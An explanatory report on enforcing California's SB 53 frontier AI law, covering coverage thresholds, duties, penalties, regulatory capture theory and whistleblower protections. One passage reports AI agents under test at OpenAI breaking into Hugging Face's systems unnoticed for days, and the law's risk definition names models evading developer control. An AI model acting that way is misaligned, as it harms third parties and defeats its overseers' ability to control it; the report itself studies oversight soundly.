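# Whistleblowers, incident reports and watchdogs in the enforcement of California's frontier AI law

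## What California's frontier AI law requires and who enforces it

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a California law covering the most powerful AI models and the companies that build them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish how they manage the risk of very large accidents and misuse, follow what they publish, and report certain incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

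The law was the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose something else, and their report recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Those checks depend on what the state can find out about companies it has largely left to manage themselves.

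### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes duties on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer can therefore become large on 1 January without changing its models. It need not have its headquarters in California, and the state is likely to apply the law to companies that sell their AI products there, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary.

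It is hard to establish which companies pass these tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. A Brookings article puts the number of covered companies at roughly five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But the same article says that no current model reaches 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with its own list and contradicts the Institute's count. Anthropic is not in the Institute's count, but it published a framework in December 2025 expressly to comply with SB 53, so it treats itself as covered.

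The Institute counted only what was publicly known, and companies don't have to announce how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to infer it. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for models above a threshold ten times lower, it reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware. It then searched public benchmarks for scores at least as high as those of models known to exceed that threshold. A published safety policy is weak evidence that the law covers a company, because companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including smaller firms such as Magic and Cohere.

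SB 53 does not provide for a public register of the companies it covers, and in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still treated coverage as a choice for California to make in implementing the law. OpenAI meets both the revenue and computing thresholds, and Anthropic acts as if it does. Google, Meta and Microsoft easily exceed the revenue threshold, but it is uncertain whether they meet the computing one. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them.

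### What covered developers must do

Some duties bind every frontier developer and others only the large ones.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish it by the time a new or substantially modified model goes out; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
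| Incident report | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Truthful statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, none about compliance with the framework either |

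The law centres on the framework, in which a developer describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The incident reports and the internal-use summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also coordinates the state's disaster response. The statute lists four kinds of event that count as a "critical safety incident". The ban on false statements exempts statements a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

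Most of these duties lead back to one term, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must cause it by one of these routes:

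- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

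The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the definition's threshold, and that a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate events at different times might never meet the single-incident test. A cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the second route, whatever its scale. Critics who spoke to CalMatters, a Californian news outlet, objected to larger omissions, such as disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. A developer can therefore do something most people would call dangerous without triggering the duties that depend on this definition.

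### Penalties and the officials behind them

A large frontier developer that breaches one of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty; OES, cities, victims and advocacy groups cannot. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a breach that lasts for months might be one violation or many.

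SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 itself sets no civil penalty if they fail to do so. By the Institute's January 2026 count, xAI was one of these smaller developers.

Amendments to meet opponents' concerns cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes. For a company with just enough revenue to count as "large", $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

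OES has a narrower role. It receives reports, must review the incident reports that developers send, and may pass them on to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in over a danger when no law has been broken.

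### Why enforcement depends on detection

Regulators rarely begin with a lawsuit. In Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement theory of *responsive regulation*, they start with persuasion and turn to heavier measures when a firm does not respond. Ayres and Braithwaite arranged these measures in an *enforcement pyramid*, with advice at the base, where most cases should end, and closure or the loss of a licence at the top.

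Suppose a health inspector finds raw chicken stored above the salad in a restaurant's fridge. She explains the danger and asks the owner to move it. If it is still there on her next visit, she issues a written warning, and after that a fine. An owner who ignores the fine loses the right to open the kitchen. Most owners move the chicken when she first asks, partly because they understand the danger and partly because they know penalties will follow if they don't.

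A regulator needs new information for each step up that pyramid. The inspector has to find the chicken, and then find out whether the owner moved it. A regulator that doesn't learn of a breach cannot use even the most severe sanctions, and if it doesn't learn what happened after its warning, it cannot tell whether to escalate or leave the firm alone.

The same dependence shows up in the arithmetic of deterrence. A firm that weighs a breach purely by cost compares what it would gain with the expected penalty:

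expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

Suppose a developer would save $300,000 by skipping a safety test that its framework promises, and would pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million if the Attorney General found out and won in court. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, which is less than the developer would save. The expected penalty would exceed the savings only if the chance rose above 30%. Since the statute caps the fine, the state can strengthen this deterrent only by detecting more violations. And if the test would delay a product launch worth more than $1 million to the company, a single fine would be too small to deter it even if detection were certain.

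The formula leaves out other reasons to comply. Companies care about their reputations and about other lawsuits, and many of their employees want to follow the rules, which is why the pyramid includes persuasion. A developer may well run the test anyway. But bad publicity also depends on somebody finding out about a breach, and an official cannot persuade a company to correct one that nobody has noticed.

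### Why breaches are hard to see

SB 53 has no close equivalent of three things a restaurant health inspector relies on: a hygiene code written by the authorities, a right to enter the kitchen, and an agency that employs her to inspect it.

Developers write their own rules under the law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. To find a breach, someone must compare a company's conduct with that company's own document, which is hard to do if the document is vague. It also matters which document is used. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, and an older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law requires. A departure from the voluntary policy would not by itself breach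 the duty to follow the framework. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic argues that the law nonetheless stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. That is fair for changes to the published text. It is harder to catch a company that leaves the text unchanged but stops following it, because the evidence is in internal test results, messages and decisions that outsiders do not see.

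Much of the risk also arises inside the company, before a model reaches any customer. The law requires transparency reports only when a model is released. For internal use, the state relies on summaries that the developer writes. The statute exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them. Sometimes even the developer does not know what its models are doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next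 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

The law does not create an inspectorate either. SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models with authority over auditing standards, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. The final text gives neither OES nor the Attorney General any new power to enter a developer's premises, demand its records or test its models. As written, the statute gives government mainly the power to receive and read documents, though Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as empowering government to verify what companies claim. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

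California may change this. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) went further and recommended safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations would need legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on them from January 2027.

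Until then, the Attorney General has to learn of breaches mainly from employees who report what they see at work, the incident reports that developers file with OES, and *watchdogs*, which are organisations outside industry and government that check developers' conduct against their commitments or the law.

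## Why responsive regulation gives outside groups a role

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that watchdogs and other outside groups should do more than report breaches. These groups should also see what the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with firms, and go to court themselves if it fails to act. Ayres and Braithwaite called this *tripartism* because it adds a third party to the usual relationship between regulator and firm.

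A regulator that starts with persuasion needs a good relationship with the firms it oversees, and over the years it may come to see things their way. It may then stop moving up the enforcement pyramid even when a firm is plainly breaking the law. Tripartism is meant to fix this weakness in responsive regulation while preserving the good relationship.

### The game between regulator and firm

The argument starts from a model by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

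Scholz's example is sulphur pollution. The firm either complies with the rules or evades them. The regulator either cooperates, by monitoring lightly and overlooking technical violations, or punishes, by monitoring closely and enforcing every rule to the letter. The table gives the annual cut in pollution and the firm's total annual cost, including sanctions.

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
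|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

A firm that complies under a punishing regulator pays the most, because it pays to develop a cleaner production process and the regulator then insists that it also install the scrubber that the rules require.

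Evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the regulator does, and punishing removes another 25 tons whatever the firm does. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades and the regulator punishes, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. They could have removed 100 tons for $2 million by cooperating.

Most regulators and firms will deal with each other again, though, and that makes evasion riskier. Suppose the regulator plays *tit for tat*: it begins by cooperating, punishes after the firm evades, and goes back to cooperating once the firm complies. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million. The next year it complies, but the regulator is still punishing it for the year before, so it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. If δ is the weight that the firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's, it does better to comply when:

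$1 million < δ × $2 million, or δ > 0.5

A firm that plans to evade permanently faces the same threshold, since it saves $1 million the first year and loses $1 million every year after. The weight δ depends on how much the firm cares about future money and how likely it thinks another round is. A company that expects to face the same regulator for decades has good reason to comply, while one about to leave the industry has much less.

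### How cooperation can turn into capture

Long relationships also make corruption easier. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms and avoid prosecuting them if the agencies oversaw few companies or a single industry, if the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. These conditions make repeated dealings more likely, so the game would predict the result. But we would expect the same result if industry had *captured* the agencies, so that they served the firms at the public's expense.

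Police forces have the same problem. Corruption is more common in squads that deal with illegal gambling and prostitution, where officers meet the same lawbreakers year after year, than among officers who investigate burglaries. The classic precaution is to rotate staff. Another is to replace their discretion with detailed rules. Both make capture harder, but they also remove two things cooperation needs, a continuing relationship and enough freedom to accept a better solution than the one in the rulebook.

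The book models capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. The regulator gives some weight, α, to the firm's interests and the rest to the public's:

regulator's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × public's payoff

The regulator is independent at α = 0 and wants whatever the firm wants at α = 1. Scholz's figures can illustrate the cases in between. If 25 tons of sulphur are worth $1 million, both sides' outcomes can be measured on one scale, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

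| Outcome | Firm | Independent regulator | Regulator with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm complies, regulator cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Firm complies, regulator punishes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Firm evades, regulator cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Firm evades, regulator punishes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half-captured regulator no longer gains by punishing a firm that complies (1.5 against 2), which is an improvement, but it also no longer gains by punishing a firm that evades (1 against 1.5). Once the firm realises this, it will evade and score 3. With these numbers, the regulator loses both incentives to punish as α passes one third. With other payoffs, it may lose its incentive to punish compliance at a much lower α than its incentive to punish evasion.

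Ayres and Braithwaite therefore distinguish three kinds of capture by their results:

- *Inefficient capture* spoils a working relationship. The regulator and the firm had been cooperating, the firm starts to evade, and the regulator lets it. In the sulphur example, the public loses 50 tons of pollution control so that the firm can save $1 million.
- *Zero-sum capture* begins with the two sides in conflict. The regulator gives up punishing, and the firm carries on evading. It saves $2 million, and 25 more tons go into the air. Society as a whole may gain or lose, depending on what a ton is worth, but firms that obey the law are at a disadvantage.
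- *Efficient capture* also begins in conflict, but both sides end up cooperating. The regulator starts to care about the firm's costs and drops its demand for the redundant scrubber, and the firm complies. Pollution falls by another 25 tons, and the firm saves $1 million.

Some capture can be good, because a firm's owners, workers and customers are part of society, and a regulator that ignores their costs will demand measures whose costs outweigh their benefits. The aim is a regulator that is reasonable with firms that comply and still punishes firms that don't.

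The book treats leniency towards cheats as the more common of the two possible failings. A third of the 96 Australian agencies had not prosecuted anyone in three years. That is only suggestive, since an agency whose firms all complied would not prosecute anyone either. Capture can happen without bribes or even lobbying, because some regulators dislike conflict and prosecuting a company involves a lot of it.

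### Adding a third player

The book's remedy is to give a public-interest group three powers:

1. The group and all its members get access to all the information that is available to the regulator.
2. The group gets a seat at the negotiating table when the firm and the regulator make deals.
3. The group gets the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

SB 53 withholds at least the last of these, since only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

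Workplace safety is the simplest example, and most Australian states had reformed their laws roughly along these lines by the time the book appeared. Elected union safety representatives walk round the site with the government inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representatives can take the enforcement action themselves.

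It matters that outside groups can join the regulator's meetings with the firm, because personal contact sways officials. Robert Kagan studied the agency that ran the American wage and price freeze of 1971 and found that applicants who made their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those who wrote in. If only the firm meets officials in person, outside groups lack that advantage.

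Giving an independent group the right to sue can make evasion more expensive than compliance. Suppose compliance costs a firm $2 million, but the firm has captured its regulator and pays only $1 million if it evades and nobody acts. If the group reads the regulator's file and wins in court, evasion costs the firm $3 million, the same as if the regulator had punished it.

The firm could try to win over the group as well. But a single lawsuit is enough to spoil its plan, so it would have to win over every group that has the right to sue:

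cost of capture = cost of winning over one body × (number of groups + 1)

To evade the rules without punishment, a firm must win over the regulator and every outside group. Suppose each costs $400,000 to win over, and evasion would save the firm $1 million however many groups there are. Capturing the regulator alone is well worth the money. With one group the total rises to $800,000, which is still less than the firm would save, but with two it rises to $1.2 million, which is more. Some people also can't be bought at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whom no sensible company would try to bribe. If one group is like that, the firm wastes whatever it spends on the others.

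Outside groups also put pressure on the regulator, because they can expose its failure to act on a breach. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work on tit for tat Scholz drew on, used the term *metanorm* for a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. This pressure may help honest regulators. An inspector can be tough without seeming hostile by telling a company that she has to impose a penalty because the group will go to court if she doesn't.

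### Who watches the outside group

If firms can capture regulators, they can capture campaigners too. Adding another body to watch the campaigners would not solve the problem, because somebody would then have to watch that body.

Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose *contestable guardianship*, an idea they took from the economic theory of contestable markets. According to that theory, a company with few competitors will still keep its prices down if a new one could easily enter and take its customers. In the same way, a group that has become too lenient should fear that a rival will replace it. Other groups can compete for its role in the regulatory process, and its members can vote out its leaders. If every existing group betrays its cause, citizens can found a new one.

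This depends on members and rivals knowing what the group agreed to, which is one reason the first power extends to all the group's members and not just its officers. Only a few of them need to pay attention. One of the book's authors had headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which placed consumer representatives on government committees. Few consumers ever read the representatives' reports, but enough people did to get a representative removed occasionally.

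The book acknowledges that contestability is hard to achieve, and that real markets seldom fit the economic theory either. A rival group needs staff, money and expertise before its threat to step in is credible. In a technical field with only two or three competent organisations, the incumbent may face little risk of being replaced.

### Groups that fight too hard

The right to sue works against reasonable regulators as well as captured ones. In the model, cooperation lasts only if the regulator and every group avoid aggressive enforcement. One aggressive group could therefore end an arrangement that was removing 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. This was Ayres and Braithwaite's main worry about their own proposal. Campaigners may enjoy a fight, and an environmental group that becomes conciliatory may lose members and donations. There was also some evidence for the worry. Scholz compared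 workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved.

They doubted that Scholz's result counted against tripartism. He had measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and workers may complain more because enforcement is failing. Filing complaints is also almost the only option for people who have no formal role in enforcement.

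Their main reply is that exclusion makes groups aggressive. A group that doesn't know whether a firm is complying has reason to punish it in either case. For example, punishment might remove 125 tons instead of 100 if the firm complies, and 75 instead of 50 if it evades. Only a group that can tell whether the firm is complying can reward it for doing so. A weak group also has little reason to protect a long-term relationship, since it may not last long enough to benefit. The book contrasts such groups with Australia's and Sweden's trade union federations, which were powerful and usually preferred to negotiate. A zealot who does go to court must still convince a judge, against evidence from both the firm and the regulator.

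This argument is persuasive for unions, which have to deal with the same employers again next year. It is less persuasive for a group that raises money through visible conflict, because access to the regulator's files does not change what its donors want. The book's answer is that members who can see what negotiation has achieved will get rid of leaders who prefer gestures to negotiation, but many campaign groups depend on donors who cannot vote out their leaders.

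The workplace safety studies the book cites found that workers were more often weak than overzealous. Joseph Rees examined an OSHA programme in which joint committees of workers and managers inspected their own sites. Most of the time somebody raised a problem, somebody else suggested a solution, and everyone agreed. This cooperation was an advantage because the programme's designers thought that enforcing the regulations could prevent only 40% to 60% of the injuries that led to lost working time. In serious disputes, however, managers sometimes announced a decision without giving reasons, and the workers gave way. Because rights alone did not make the two sides equal, Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted the state to pay for lawyers and technical advisers.

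### Groups that represent nobody

These groups also may not represent the public. Nobody elected them to enforce the law, and a small organisation with strong views may demand more than the law requires.

The book uses a bargaining example to argue that a group's excessive demands can bring the outcome closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires a firm to remove 100 tons of pollution and the firm wants to remove 80. A regulator that bargains from the legal standard may settle halfway, at 90. Suppose a group then demands 120. If it has as much bargaining power as the firm and the result falls midway between their demands, the firm removes the 100 tons the law requires. The group would have to demand more than 140 tons to leave the outcome further from the legal standard than it would be without the group. Few groups are as powerful as the firms they oppose, so in practice the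 result will usually stay below the legal standard.

Ayres and Braithwaite would choose a group in each field to represent the public interest, which they decline to define in advance. They would look for the group best able to argue for the interest that the statute protects, even if its motives are partly selfish. For example, the association of car rental firms might be the right group to police the quality of new cars. Ayres and Braithwaite think the state should empower only groups with a democratic constitution, and should shift its backing from groups losing support to groups gaining it. They also mention one proposal to let voters choose between parties' lists of approved groups, and another to give every citizen vouchers that direct public money to the groups they prefer.

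These proposals leave a good deal of power with politicians, who could choose a docile group as easily as a vigorous one. *Really Responsive Regulation*, by Baldwin and Black (2008), reports critics' warnings that empowered groups may turn into "shadow regulators", that people will argue endlessly about whether the groups are representative, and that three-way negotiations may end in deadlock. In the United States, where regulatory disputes often go to court, trust between the parties may never develop. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects more broadly that the proposal underrates how subtly and in how many ways interest groups exert influence. The book's replies show that a scheme could be designed to avoid each of these dangers, but not that a legislature would adopt one.

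### The problem of detection

The argument so far assumes that somebody knows what the firm is doing. Baldwin and Black complain that responsive regulation and its main rivals contain plenty of advice on how to respond to a breach but much less on how to find one. They draw on fifty interviews at Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, covering seven areas of enforcement.

Sea fishing was especially difficult to monitor because boats move around, there are many places to land or hide a catch, and inspectors could check only a very small share of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied heavily on fishing crews to report their own catches, and under-reporting was widespread. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that it was impossible to know how many violations went undetected.

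The sulphur game shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a firm gives next year's costs 80% of the weight it gives this year's. If the regulator notices every violation, evading saves the firm $1 million now and costs it $2 million next year, which it weighs as $1.6 million, so it complies. If the regulator notices only half of them, the expected cost falls to $0.8 million, and evasion pays. Tit for tat then no longer works, even though nobody has captured the regulator and its sanctions are as severe as before. Ayres and Braithwaite listed among the limits of their model that regulators seldom know how far firms comply and that firms may hide the evidence.

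Agencies without the resources to detect violations themselves often rely on tip-offs, hotlines and whistleblowers. Baldwin and Black note that much of this information is unreliable, and that a regulator cannot tell from tips how much it is missing. Enforcement can also make detection harder, because companies that fear prosecution may stop sharing information. A regulator that escalates against one firm may therefore learn less from the others.

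Baldwin and Black also doubt that the step-by-step approach suits every danger. If a firm's first breach could be a catastrophe, it makes little sense to give a gentle warning and wait for a second, so the regulator may have to start near the top of the pyramid. It would then need its information before any harm occurs, and it would have fewer chances to correct a mistake. A firm can also follow every rule and still cause damage that the rules do not cover. Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to keep checking whether their detection methods work, and to change them when they don't.

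### Testing the theory

When Ayres and Braithwaite published their case for tripartism, they described it as purely theoretical and not ready to put into practice. They suggested trying tripartism first in nursing homes, with elected councils of residents as the third party. Few people have less power than nursing home residents, so if it worked there, it could probably work elsewhere.

Researchers have since tested the part of the theory that concerns the regulator and the firm. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) used survey responses from 999 large Australian businesses, collected in 2004 and 2005, to measure how firms perceived the regulator's moves and countermoves during investigation and enforcement. The paper looked for two versions of responsiveness, tit for tat and a "restorative justice" version that relies more on respectful dialogue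 and putting things right.

They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes and none on behaviour. These results support the theory only weakly, but they don't refute it. The survey recorded what firms thought the regulator was doing, and it is hard to measure the effects of a strategy that the regulator hardly used.

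A second analysis of the same survey was more favourable. The regulator was the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, whose chair until 2003, Allan Fels, was famous for publicising his cases against big business. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) found that firms managed compliance better, and had better attitudes towards it, if they saw the commission as both strong and fair. But only a minority saw it that way, and a firm's own resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

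The page *responsive regulation* on Braithwaite's own website points to more than 100 further working papers on tax enforcement, many of which draw on qualitative evaluations. But a review of the international literature at the Victoria University of Wellington did not settle the question, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) reports that it is still not known whether the approach works better on average than the alternatives, or where it works best. There is even less evidence for tripartism, because the Australian survey tested only how firms and their regulator dealt with each other.

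### Supplying information and holding the regulator to account

An outside group with all three powers can tell the regulator things it doesn't know, and can challenge the regulator if it knows about a breach and does nothing.

Suppose the nursing home's inspector, owner and residents' council agree on a way to stop meals arriving cold. The inspector returns once a year, but the residents eat the food every day, so they will be the first to know if the plan fails. They supply information when they tell the inspector. Holding her to account is different. If she lets the matter drop, they can do that only if they know what she decided and can challenge it, for example by taking the home to court themselves.

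Information lets the regulator see whether the firm is complying or evading, while accountability affects what the regulator does once it knows. More tips will not make a captured regulator act, since it may already know enough to do so. A right to sue is of little use to a group without evidence.

The two jobs also suit different people. An informant has to be close to the firm and needs a safe way to pass on what she sees, but she does not need to know anything about the regulator's other dealings. Someone who holds the regulator to account can work at a distance from the firm, as long as they can find out what the regulator knew and force it to respond. Nursing home residents and union safety representatives could do both jobs because they spend their days inside the place the state regulates. An outside campaign group would depend on the regulator's files, which will not mention a breach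 that nobody inside has reported.

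## How the law protects employees who report

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, forbids employers in every industry from punishing employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which apply only to frontier developers and protect some of their employees when they report dangers, even if no law has been broken.

The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that AI needed the addition because AI companies faced so few rules that an employee could see something dangerous and have no breach to report. In older industries, they said, a safety hazard usually breaks some rule, so section 1102.5 protects the person who reports it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version, quotes their letter.

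### Two tiers of protection

Any employee of a frontier developer may report a breach of law under section 1102.5. SB 53 widened what these employees can report by creating new legal duties. If a company hides a critical safety incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or stops following its framework, its employees may now be able to report a breach of state law. Before 2026, the same conduct might have broken only company policy.

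If the company has broken no law, only a *covered employee* is protected for reporting a danger. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The table compares the old and new sections, both of which a covered employee can rely on. The text of the new section comes from the law the California Legislature enacted, and the text of the old one comes from FindLaw, a legal reference site.

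| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they may report | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A breach of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Whom they may tell | Any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
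| Belief they need | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| What the employer may not use to stop them | Rules, regulations and policies | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts |
| Exception for trade secrets | Yes | None stated |

The last two rows could matter a good deal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warns that companies can defeat a whistleblower law by making employees sign broad non-disclosure agreements, unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable. SB 53 stops frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but Section 1102.5 doesn't mention contracts. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for disclosing trade secrets, and a developer may well regard its test results as trade secrets. A covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53 therefore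 seems safer than a colleague in another department who reports the same breach.

It is unclear which employees the law covers, and the courts may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI sets out a broad reading and a narrow one. The broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. The narrow reading might include only those members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

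The wording gives the broad reading some support. In companies' own incident reports, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, but the Labor Code also counts access that causes damage to property. This makes it easier to argue that security staff are responsible for dealing with such incidents. The Labor Code definitions also cover general-purpose models of any size, while most of the law's other duties apply only to those above the computing threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models.

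Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each one a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A company that chooses the written notice has to decide who should receive it, so employees who get one learn that the company considers them covered. Those left out may conclude that they have no protection, although a court could find that they do.

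### Whom an employee may tell

A covered employee can report a concern about catastrophic risk to her manager, a covered colleague with the authority to look into it, the Attorney General or a federal authority. She doesn't have to raise it inside the company first.

OES, which handles emergencies and receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on that list. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports a breach of law to OES, because OES is a government agency. But if she fears a catastrophe and the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects her for telling the Attorney General but not for telling OES.

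Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, sees other gaps in the law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress. "Attorney General" fairly clearly means California's, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report every year to the state legislature on covered employees' disclosures. The federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. It is still unclear whether a member of Congress counts as one.

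Covered employees may also use a hotline that the Attorney General runs for whistleblowers in all industries. The statute that set it up, *Labor Code section 1102.7* (reproduced by Public.Law), requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI therefore overstates the problem for hotline callers when it says that the outside channels carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. But the guarantee covers only the initial review, and a caller cannot know how long that will last. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request.

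### How sure she must be

The law protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a breach or a danger, even if she is wrong. Suppose she checks her company's records, finds no results for a promised test, and reports that the company released a model without it. If another team had run the test and filed the results elsewhere, she would still be protected because she had good grounds for her report.

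An employee has to show that she had reasonable grounds for believing that a foreseeable and material catastrophic risk existed, but she doesn't have to prove that it did. The words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition are open to argument. Luskin goes further and argues that a whistleblower would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, which is much harder than showing that she acted in good faith.

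Employees can still struggle to have reasonable grounds for a forecast. An engineer will find it much harder to estimate how many people a new model might kill than to check whether a test took place, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that employees who cannot make that estimate will keep quiet.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive that report.

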